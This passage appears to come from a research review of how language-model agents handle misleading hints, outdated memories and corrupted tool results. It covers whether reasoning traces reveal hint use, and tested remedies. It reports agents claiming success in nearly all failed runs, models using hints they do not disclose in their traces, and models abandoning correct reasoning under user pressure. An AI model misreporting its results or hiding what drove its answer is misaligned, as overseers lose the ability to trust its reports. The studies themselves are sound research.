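Pu and colleagues also gave agents tested corrections from other situations. Corrections matched to the task raised two agents' scores by 18.5 and 8.2 points, whereas mismatched corrections lowered them by about a point. Agents changed their actions less often after a mismatched correction, but about four in five of those changes were harmful, compared with one in ten after a matched correction. A correction that worked once is therefore of little use unless the system can also identify where it applies.

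### Lessons that used to be right

Sometimes the task stays the same but the tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simple calendar, task-list and email services. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and correctly lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field to "guests", but the agent uses "attendees" again when it schedules another meeting. The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so it saves a meeting with no participants.

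The researchers compared agents with no experience of the service, agents whose experience was still valid, and agents whose experience was out of date.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Incomplete documentation might state that a task's priority is a number from 1 to 4 without explaining whether 1 or 4 is the highest. An agent without experience has to guess, while an agent with valid experience doesn't. Outdated experience is worse than guessing because the agent confidently chooses the wrong answer.

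Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time when the new field name was visible to them. Reusing a method that worked last time is often sensible, since most tools do not change between two requests, but it is harder to justify when the agent can see the new name. When only the documentation contained the answer, agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, compared with 70% to 100% for agents without experience. With complete documentation, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

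Agents with outdated experience did worse as they accumulated more of it, succeeding 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% of the time after ten. Storing the experience as notes or reusable scripts instead of leaving it in the conversation reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised success to 99%, but barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer. Asking the agent to read back what the service had saved raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls compared with an agent whose experience was valid.

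These results depend on agents gaining the experience themselves. Many studies of memory instead give the agent a history that researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues also tested this, using histories in which the agent makes a correct request and then reads back the result. After the service changed, agents given such a history succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. The agents given a written history copied its habit of checking along with the outdated request, reading back their results in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for the other agents.

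When the researchers deleted the checking step from the written history, success fell to 58%. Real agents often skip this step, so a test whose written history includes it can make a memory system look much safer than it is.

### Checking a lesson against its source

Agents can check many of these lessons if they still have the original run. In WikiTrace, each lesson comes with its conditions for use, a link to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and a link to the full record of actions and observations. The agent sees all the lessons at the start and is told to open the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

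Lee and colleagues give an example from Minecraft crafting in which a lesson from a failed run wrongly advised against a method that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful run, saw that the method had worked, and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no links to the records of past runs followed the wrong advice and failed.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Wrong or out-of-scope items caused 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace, which cost 17% more per task.

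The agent left the links closed in most runs. In the three simulated worlds where the researchers measured this, it opened them in 22% of runs on tasks that it always solved without memory, and in 44% of runs on tasks that it never solved without memory. When it opened a link after running into a problem, it scored 10.4 points higher than an agent with lessons alone on the same tasks, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. In 43% of the runs in which it opened a link, the agent changed its plan because of the linked run.

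Some of WikiTrace's benefit may come from its instructions about when to doubt a lesson rather than from its links. The agent with lessons alone did not receive these instructions. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent opened no links, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone and reported using fewer lessons. Giving both agents the same instructions would separate the two effects.

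If the memory system has discarded the source, the agent cannot check the lesson this way. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, which comes to $46. A model accepts a false claim that the pens cost $27 in total, and calculates $55. If the memory stores only "the total was $55", the model cannot recalculate the total, so telling it later that it got the pens wrong does not help. The model can work out the correct total if the memory holds the quantities and prices instead.

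Without the prices, the model cannot recover the total. Four of the eight models that Kwon tested repeated the wrong total from memory, although with an empty memory they responded that they didn't know. The other four usually declined to answer, whether the memory was wrong or empty. But when they had to fill in a field, as many software tools require, they entered the wrong value from memory 72% to 100% of the time, and never entered it when the memory was empty.

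Kwon proposes storing the information needed to recalculate the answer instead of the answer itself. Later corrections worked 49% to 88% of the time when a weaker model wrote the memory using a one-line instruction to do this, and every time when a frontier model wrote it. Adding irrelevant text to the original memory did not help, so the improvement came from the kind of information stored rather than its length.

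Kwon tested four frontier models as customer service agents with a tool that required them to act on a remembered value. When the models could escalate the case, they took a wrong action at most 7% of the time. When Kwon removed that option, three of them acted on the wrong value and Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

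## Whether the written reasoning shows that a hint was checked

Reasoning traces often contain sentences such as "let me verify this", but these are weak evidence that a model checked a hint. A model can write one without testing anything, or it can run a sound test and ignore the result. For example, agents with a corrupted code executor often wrote down the right value and then reported the wrong one.

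Mentioning a hint, using it, testing it, and basing the answer on that test are four different things. In the example of the triangle with sides of 5 and 8 and an angle of 60 degrees, a note recommends the Pythagorean theorem. The model mentions the note if its trace refers to it. It uses the note if the note affects its answer, for instance by leading it to calculate √89. It tests the note if it looks for a right angle. It bases its answer on the test only if it drops the theorem when it finds 60 degrees instead of 90.

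### Planting a hint and reading the trace

The standard experiment measures whether models mention the hints they use.

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that names a different option.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to that option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads each trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The share that do is called the faithfulness rate.

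Researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, using similar hints that always named a wrong option.

Young scored the traces in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

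| Hint | Switches to the hinted option | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

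The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It added no text that a model could mention in its trace, so Young left it out of these rates.

The result for the professor's opinion depends heavily on the definition. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half relied on the opinion. The method also changes which models look most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the phrase search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude (68.3%).

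Across all hints, Claude's rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a different judge could all have contributed to the difference.

A model can have a high faithfulness rate without checking its hints. Every hint in this experiment was wrong, and the rate covers only cases where the model adopted the hint. A trace such as "the professor believes it is C, so I will choose C" counts as faithful, even though the model just trusted the professor. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was therefore the most likely to disclose that it had followed a wrong hint, which is useful to people reading its traces but is a different skill from rejecting wrong hints.

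A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their final answers.

### Why correct hints are harder to score

A July 2026 replication with thirty models included correct hints as well as wrong ones. Every model was more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint it had followed than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Correct hints make the experiment harder to interpret, so this gap does not establish that models hide their use of them.

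Suppose a model gets a question wrong on its own, then receives a hint naming the right option. It may copy the hint, or it may work through the problem again, reach the right answer by sound reasoning, and mention the hint only at the end as confirmation. Either way, its answer changes to match the hint. The replication's judge had instructions not to count a trace that solved the problem independently and used the hint only to confirm the result. A model that checked the hint properly could therefore get the same score as one that silently copied it.

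Some models would also have found the right answer on a second attempt without any hint. When the researchers dropped every question that a model answered correctly at least once in five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points. When they counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the trace relied on it, the gap was 21 points. Much of the original gap seems to come from the scoring, but some remained in all thirty models. One possible reason is that a model can often justify a correct answer from the question alone but needs the hint to justify a wrong one.

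Older results show that models sometimes use correct hints without mentioning them. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o competition maths problems without answer options. Without a hint, it correctly answered 17 of the 97 problems for which it gave a usable reply. When the prompt included the answer in a line marked as restricted data, it correctly answered 68 of 96, but mentioned the line in only three replies. GPT-4o could not plausibly have solved that many more problems on its own. The line also included an instruction for a research assistant to delete it before prompting the model, which may have discouraged GPT-4o from mentioning it.

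How often Gemini 2 Flash mentioned a hint depended heavily on the hint's form. When a professor gave the bare answer, the model's accuracy on the same set rose from 68% to 94%, but it never mentioned the professor's answer. When the professor gave an expression that the model had to calculate, it mentioned the hint 78% of the time, though its accuracy was only 75%. Calculating an expression usually leaves some trace in a model's working, but a model can copy a number without comment.

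### A sound trace with a wrong answer

A model can reject a hint for good reasons in its written reasoning and then follow the hint in its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* by challenging models' answers eight times in a row. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer, but no new evidence.

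In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and concluded in its trace that the answer was still C, but it replied with D.

For each question the model initially answered correctly, the researchers found the first wrong reply and had another model identify the conclusion reached in the reasoning trace. The table gives the results for two sets of 700 questions, with the model's thinking mode on and off.

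| Questions and mode | First wrong replies | Trace still right | Trace wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, thinking | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| General knowledge, no thinking | 179 | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro, no thinking | 82 | 12 | 70 |

With thinking on, the trace was still right in half of the cases where the model gave in, compared with only 13% to 15% with thinking off. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates this mismatch between the trace and the answer. The counts suggest a less worrying explanation, that the share rose mostly because thinking greatly reduced the number of cases where the reasoning also went wrong, from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. The number of cases with a sound trace rose only from 23 to 34 and from 12 to 20.

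GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, read 100 traces that the first judge had marked as right. It extracted the same answer from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and disagreed about one. Some traces were therefore less decisive than the two-way split implies.

The researchers also measured which option the model assigned the highest probability immediately after its trace. That option was correct in 84% of the mismatched cases, so the model usually went wrong while writing its reply. The harm was greatest in rounds where the user had named a wrong option.

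A disagreement between the trace and the reply is a good reason to check again, but it does not show which to believe. On the general-knowledge questions, Li and colleagues had the model rewrite such replies to match the trace's conclusion. This made 56% of the affected answers wrong and corrected only 13%. After several challenges, the trace contained the user's suggestion as well as the right answer, and the rewritten reply often adopted the suggestion.

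GPT-OSS-20B seems to behave similarly, with a sound trace in 9 of its 17 first wrong replies on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers ran without its thinking mode, had a sound trace in 2 of 9. These samples are too small to show how common the problem is in other models.

### A wrong trace with the right answer

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started models' traces with a deliberate arithmetic mistake and let the models continue.

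In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers inserted the line "3 + 4 = 6" into the model's reasoning trace. The model then calculated that ten eggs were left and ended the trace with $20. Its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total of $18, without mentioning the mistake.

On school maths problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave a right answer after a wrong trace 55% to 77% of the time. They corrected the mistake within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. In other experiments, models often wrote "Wait" when they recovered from a wrong step, but a reader looking for such expressions of doubt here would have missed nearly all of the corrections.

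The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again. To test these explanations, Phan and colleagues wrote new problems with different numbers and settings. In separate runs on the original problems, they either removed the question, leaving only the faulty trace, or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often a faulty trace still led to a right answer.

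| Model | Original problems | New problems | Question removed | Answer must refer to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% |

The new problems rule out memorised answers as the main explanation. Removing the question shows that the models do not need to go back to it, but it does not fully rule out that they solve the problem again, because the faulty trace may contain all the necessary numbers. In the egg example, the trace still includes the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the $2 price, so the model can redo the addition.

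For such a simple mistake, redoing the sum is much the same as checking it. More importantly, the correction did not appear in the trace.

Phan and colleagues also found that a model's activations differed between answers that corrected an inserted error and ordinary answers. Adding this difference to the activations made the model about five percentage points better at finding errors in a set of ready-made solutions to olympiad-level maths problems, and subtracting it made the model worse. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about errors that is missing from the model's trace.

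These silent corrections are much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. On the same school problems without an inserted error, the four models reached a right answer after only about 5% to 11% of their wrong traces. In ordinary use, a wrong trace is still a strong sign of a wrong answer, at least for these models.

### Checks that do not affect the answer

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps that four reasoning models wrote while solving maths problems. About 85% to 95% of the checks on earlier results confirmed them and changed nothing.

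Checks that mostly confirm earlier work can still be real, since a careful person who rechecks mostly correct work will also mostly confirm it. To find out whether a check matters, a tester needs to see what happens when the earlier work is wrong.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this by slightly changing the numbers in a trace. They asked for the model's answer immediately after a given step, with that step intact or altered. They repeated the comparison with all the earlier steps altered too. The step's score is

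½(|*a*₁ − *a*₀| + |*b*₁ − *b*₀|).

Here *a*₁ is the probability that the model gives its original final answer when the step and all earlier steps are intact, and *a*₀ is that probability when only the step is altered. The values *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. For example, if altering a check lowers the probability from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are altered, the score is ½(0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. This check barely affects the answer when the earlier work is correct, but matters when that work contains mistakes.

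On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6. Some of these steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier calculation but left a correct check after it, and the model still gave the wrong answer, so the check did not determine the result. The score may underestimate the influence of other steps because it misses effects that appear only later in the reasoning.

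Models may also settle on an answer before their written reasoning ends. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nine models' internal activations to estimate how strongly each model favoured the correct answer after each step. In many traces, this estimate stopped changing while the written reasoning continued. The researchers report that the favoured answer never changed during such steps in 314 cases, but they had selected the steps because the estimate barely moved. Better evidence comes from their test of replacing these steps with other text, which changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

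### Coherent explanations of wrong answers

A model can also argue well from a wrong starting point. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring, a short passage that looked relevant but changed neither the correct answer nor the method for finding it. Another model graded the replies against worked solutions.

| When asked for an explanation | Without the red herring | With the red herring |
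|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning is correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The red herring lowered accuracy by 13 points but barely affected coherence. With the red herring, 50.9% of the answers were wrong and 15.4% of the replies were incoherent. Even if every incoherent reply had a wrong answer, about 70% of the wrong answers would still have followed from their stated reasoning.

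Here the explanation may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the explanation with a worked solution, but not by checking only whether the conclusion follows. Reasoning models did not have a clear advantage. Models that reason by default lost 11 points of accuracy across all versions of the test, while models without a reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

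### Which evidence is stronger

The best evidence of checking is how a model's answers change when the hint or the problem changes. For the triangle, a tester can keep the Pythagorean note and change the angle from 60 to 90 degrees. A model that checks the note should answer 7 at 60 degrees and √89 at 90, while one that follows it blindly will answer √89 both times. Some of the problems must again be ones that the model cannot solve alone, because otherwise a model that discards every hint would seem to be checking them.

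Calls that fetch new evidence leave a record, so an observer can judge whether a call could have exposed the mistake. Opening the original run that a stored lesson came from could expose it, but rerunning a sum on an executor that always makes the same error could not. Even a well-chosen call shows only that the model obtained evidence. In some of the search experiments, the agents had the decisive passage and still failed to give an answer.

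A model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it checked a hint, though it can be good evidence that it did not. If the model writes "the source is verified, so I will use its answer", there is good reason to doubt the result. The absence of such a sentence offers little reassurance, because the model may have used the hint without mentioning it.

Someone judging a single answer cannot measure a yield rate or a correction rate, but can rerun the question several times, both without the hint and with the hint changed to name another answer. If the model's answer changes to match each new hint and its explanation sounds equally convincing every time, the explanation is not evidence that the model checked the hint.

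## Ways to make models check, and what they cost

A remedy should raise a model's resistance, which is how often it keeps a right answer after a wrong hint, without making it ignore right hints. Raising resistance alone is easy. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only to resist pressure to change its answer. It resisted every time, even when the pressure was worded in new ways, but it changed its answer in response to real evidence only 1% of the time. Ma and colleagues also found that training against sycophancy often made models worse at updating their answers.

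*Resist and Update* proposes adjusting the model while it answers instead of training it. This method scored 92% for resisting pressure and 100% for updating on evidence. The result is encouraging, but telling pressure from evidence is easier than telling a false document from a true one.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models that had web search, a sub-agent or a code executor:

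- **Compare:** compare the tool's result with what you already know and with the task's constraints.
- **Verify:** if the result conflicts with what you know, use the tool again to look for independent evidence. For search, this meant one new query with a different framing.
- **Disclose:** if the evidence conflicts, tell the user about the competing claims and explain which one you use.

In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy when the tool was correct, and the second is the adoption rate when it was corrupted.

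| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2%, 75.4% | 90.9%, 67.6% | 94.2%, 70.0% | 93.3%, 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1%, 39.0% | 63.7%, 29.3% | 69.9%, 35.2% | 66.4%, 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8%, 40.2% | 100.0%, 31.2% | 99.9%, 30.4% | 99.9%, 38.6% |

Verify offers the best balance because it reduces adoption with all three tools and barely lowers accuracy when the tools are correct. Without tools, the models answered only about 53% of the search questions and 86% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so they must still have been using the tools under Verify.

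Compare reduces search adoption more than Verify does, but part of the difference comes from a change in which questions the models searched for. On questions where a model saw the wrong answer both with and without the instruction, Compare lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points and Verify by 4.0.

Almost all of the drop in search accuracy under the Compare instruction comes from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The average of the other five models barely changed. In the corrupted condition, the wrong answer reached Qwen in only 204 of 418 runs (49%), compared with about 90% without the instruction. Qwen probably skipped many searches and relied on its own knowledge, so it missed correct results as well as corrupted ones.

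With Verify, the models still adopted 70% of the wrong search answers. One reason is that the instruction applies only when a result conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. Adoption fell from 72.6% to 66.5% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 77.6% for facts that change quickly, where the model may have no reliable answer to compare with the result. The experiment also corrupted the results of every new query, so a second search could not find the correct answer. Verify might work better on the real web, where a second search can reach an accurate page.

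A second call to the code executor was no more useful, but the model could redo the calculation itself. Verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of these errors from 60.4% to 31.3%. It had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B or Muse-Glimmer-30B, which adopted far fewer of them to begin with.

### Labels on search results

A search provider could also label each result with its reliability or source. Yang and colleagues added such labels to the corrupted results and told the models to consider the labels. The average adoption rate was 75.4% without labels, 70.3% with reliability labeled "low" and 74.9% with it labeled "high". Numerical scores had less effect, with 71.5% adoption at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X gave rates between 71.1% and 72.4%.

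The models therefore hardly distinguished a source described as nearly always right from one described as nearly always wrong. This may be because all the results supported the same wrong answer, so the models had no other answer to choose from them. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear average effect.

Yang and colleagues did not put labels on correct results, so it is unknown whether a "low" label also makes models reject good information. A label is itself a hint, and it only helps if whoever assigns it knows which results are reliable.

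### Training on correct and corrupted results

Yang and colleagues then trained three open models in four ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** taught the model to imitate 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- **Supervised fine-tuning with recovery** added 64 runs in which an agent had resisted a corrupted result.
- **Preference training** used 327 pairs of responses to the same corrupted result and favoured the one that resisted it.
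- **Reinforcement learning** let the model write its own answers and rewarded correct ones, whether the search results were correct or corrupted.

Each cell shows the change in accuracy with correct results, then the change in adoption with corrupted ones, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
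| Supervised with recovery | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reinforcement | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models without a large loss of accuracy, but for GPT-OSS and Gemma the reductions were small enough that they could be due to chance. Supervised training made GPT-OSS worse on both measures. It trained GPT-OSS to imitate runs from Qwen, and this may have disrupted GPT-OSS's own way of using tools.

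These results show that adding a few dozen examples of good behaviour does not reliably teach a model to check. They do not rule out training as a remedy, because the training sets were small and the supervised and preference methods used the same Qwen examples for all three models.

### Why detecting an error does not fix it

The models' activations contain a strong signal that an output is corrupted, even when the models accept it. Yang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell correct outputs of the code executor from corrupted ones, using only runs in which the model had accepted the output. In three models, the probes ranked a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one corrupted output in the right order 99.3% to 100% of the time.

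The researchers then tried to use this signal to change the models' behaviour. They took the average activations after corrupted outputs, subtracted the average after correct outputs, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model worked. This technique is called steering, and its strength is how much of the direction is added. The table shows results on 100 new problems.

| Model and strength | Accuracy, correct tool | Adoption, corrupted tool | Accuracy, corrupted tool |
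|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B, 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 0.5 | 95% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |

Weak steering helped Qwen a little. Under full-strength steering, Qwen almost never gave either the tool's wrong number or the right one. The direction may signal that a number is wrong, but it does not supply the correct one. In Gemma, steering the opposite way, which should have made wrong outputs seem normal, raised accuracy with the corrupted tool from 17% to as much as 36%. The direction therefore does not simply control how much the model distrusts its tool.

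When the Qwen reasoning models reported a corrupted number, they had usually doubted it first, so detection was not the main problem. A developer could instead use a probe to trigger a separate calculation or a warning to the user, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. The probes might also work less well on search results, because a model cannot recalculate an obscure fact.

### What is left after rejecting a bad hint

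A model that rejects a bad search result has to answer from its own knowledge or find better evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how well models do this. Their agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, given correct search results, no results, or passages from the wrong pages. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

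| What the agent received | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 44.8 | 39.1 | 65.8 |
| No results | 22.3 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| Wrong passages | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

All three models did worse with wrong passages than with no passages, even though most of the wrong ones were off-topic rather than false. If the models had rejected all of them and answered from their own knowledge, GPT-4o's score would have risen to about 53, but Llama would still have scored about 3. Sceptical prompts gave only modest gains, and asking agents to search again often led them back to their own answers.

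Access to good evidence helped much more. When Qwen received a misleading result early on but could get correct results from later searches, it scored 39.1, close to its score with correct results throughout. These models are old as of late 2026, but the limit applies to any model that rejects bad evidence and has nothing better to use.

### Learning from misleading hints

In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model on misleading hints that it writes for itself. The model plays two roles, an adversary that writes the hints and a reasoner that tries to solve maths problems despite them. Both roles use the same parameters and differ only in their prompts.

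1. The reasoner attempts a problem eight times without a hint, and a program checks the answers.
2. The adversary writes two hints designed to lead the reasoner to a wrong answer.
3. The reasoner attempts the problem eight times with each hint.
4. Each hint earns a reward equal to the drop in the reasoner's success rate. If the reasoner succeeds seven times out of eight alone and three times out of eight with the hint, the reward is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5.
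5. Training updates the shared parameters to make effective hints more likely from the adversary and correct answers more likely from the reasoner, with and without hints.

The adversary gets no reward for a hint if the reasoner never solves the problem alone, or if it solves the problem just as often with the hint. The adversary therefore learns to target problems that the reasoner can solve alone but can get wrong when misled.

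The successful hints tend to start with something true and then add a false step. One problem involves a blank die and stickers numbered 1 to 6. After each roll, the next sticker goes on the top face and covers any sticker already there. The solver must find the probability that exactly one face is blank at the end, given that all the even stickers are visible. The hint's true premise is that the die is fair. Its false step is the conclusion that, by symmetry, the three odd stickers are equally likely to be covered. They are not, because five later stickers could cover the 1, but only the 6 could cover the 5. The hint's answer is therefore 1/3 instead of the correct 9/20.

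The table shows average accuracy without hints on seven sets of competition and university maths problems. The middle column is for DAPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, run with the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

Seirênes improved accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but DAPO, which used no hints, improved it by 3 to 4 points. The remaining gain is still substantial and suggests that practice with misleading hints improves reasoning in general.

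It also matters that the hints keep changing. The researchers compared the evolving hints with a fixed set that a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written in advance. The fixed hints lowered the reasoner's success rate by more than five points in 3.9% of steps in the first half of training and 1.0% in the second half. The evolving hints did so in 18.4% and 20.4% of steps.

The trained Qwen3-4B also lost less accuracy to new distractors that Gemini wrote. The loss fell from 9.4 to 4.9 on general-knowledge questions and from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science questions, but stayed at about 3 on school maths problems.

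Hints written by the trained 4B model lowered GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%. The researchers did not compare these hints with harmless text of the same length, so some of the drop may come from the extra text.

The tests don't show that the model learned to check hints. Every hint in training was meant to mislead, so the model could have learned to ignore them all.

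Training a model to follow hints, rather than check them, can make it follow unreliable ones too. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions with hints from different sources, then rewarded it for following hints. Afterwards, it also followed a weak source, even in a version of the experiment where that source gave no information about the answer.

### Resistance against receptivity

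Hussain and Nielbo argue that most remedies reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. They tested six remedies on 23 models whose simulated peers all gave the same answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how each remedy changed resistance and the correction rate, which they call receptivity.

| Remedy | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
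| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first five remedies require an immediate answer. Their average results, and the result for no remedy, fall close to a single downward line on a graph of resistance against receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a confident right peer and a confident wrong one look the same to a model with no other evidence. An instruction can make the model favour its own answer more, but it gives the model no way to determine when it should. They designed Anchored Reconsideration to escape this trade-off by telling models to judge the answers on their merits and switch only for a reason they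 could name, but its result fell on the same line.

The same downward slope appeared in 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU, and in all 23 on both GPQA and SimpleQA. These individual results matter because a line through six averages would be weak evidence by itself. Hussain and Nielbo tested only one wording of each remedy, so other wordings may do better.

Moving along the line can still help if the hints are unreliable, but it could do harm if they are good. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time alone, and Reflection changes its rates by the MMLU averages. If a share *r* of the hints is correct, the model keeps 0.8 × 0.079 × (1 − *r*) of its answers right by resisting wrong hints, and gets 0.2 × 0.153 × *r* wrong by rejecting correct ones. The gain is larger than the loss when less than about 67% of the hints are correct. For a model that is right half the time alone, the threshold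 falls to about 34%.

### Remedies that improve both

Reasoning before answering is the only remedy in the table that avoids the trade-off between resistance and receptivity, but only when the model can work out the answer. In MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend mostly on recall, resistance rose by 0.9 points and receptivity fell by 1.3. On GPQA, where the models could rarely complete the reasoning, it led to the same trade-off as the other remedies.

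Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which makes a chance result more likely. But someone who knew only their written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The receptivity gain is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

They predict that search and other tools could also improve both rates, because the evidence from these tools doesn't depend on the peers. They did not test this, but Verify gives it some support. With Verify, models adopted wrong results less often and were no less accurate when the results were correct, although the gain in search was small and the follow-up query could not return the truth. Linking stored lessons to the runs they came from also gives a model something to check, and doing so reduced memory errors and raised overall scores.

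Training can also improve both, at least when it includes good and bad hints. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong after a misleading hint. They took a right and a wrong response to each question, then trained the model to prefer the right one. The training was split equally among four situations: no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and an irrelevant hint.

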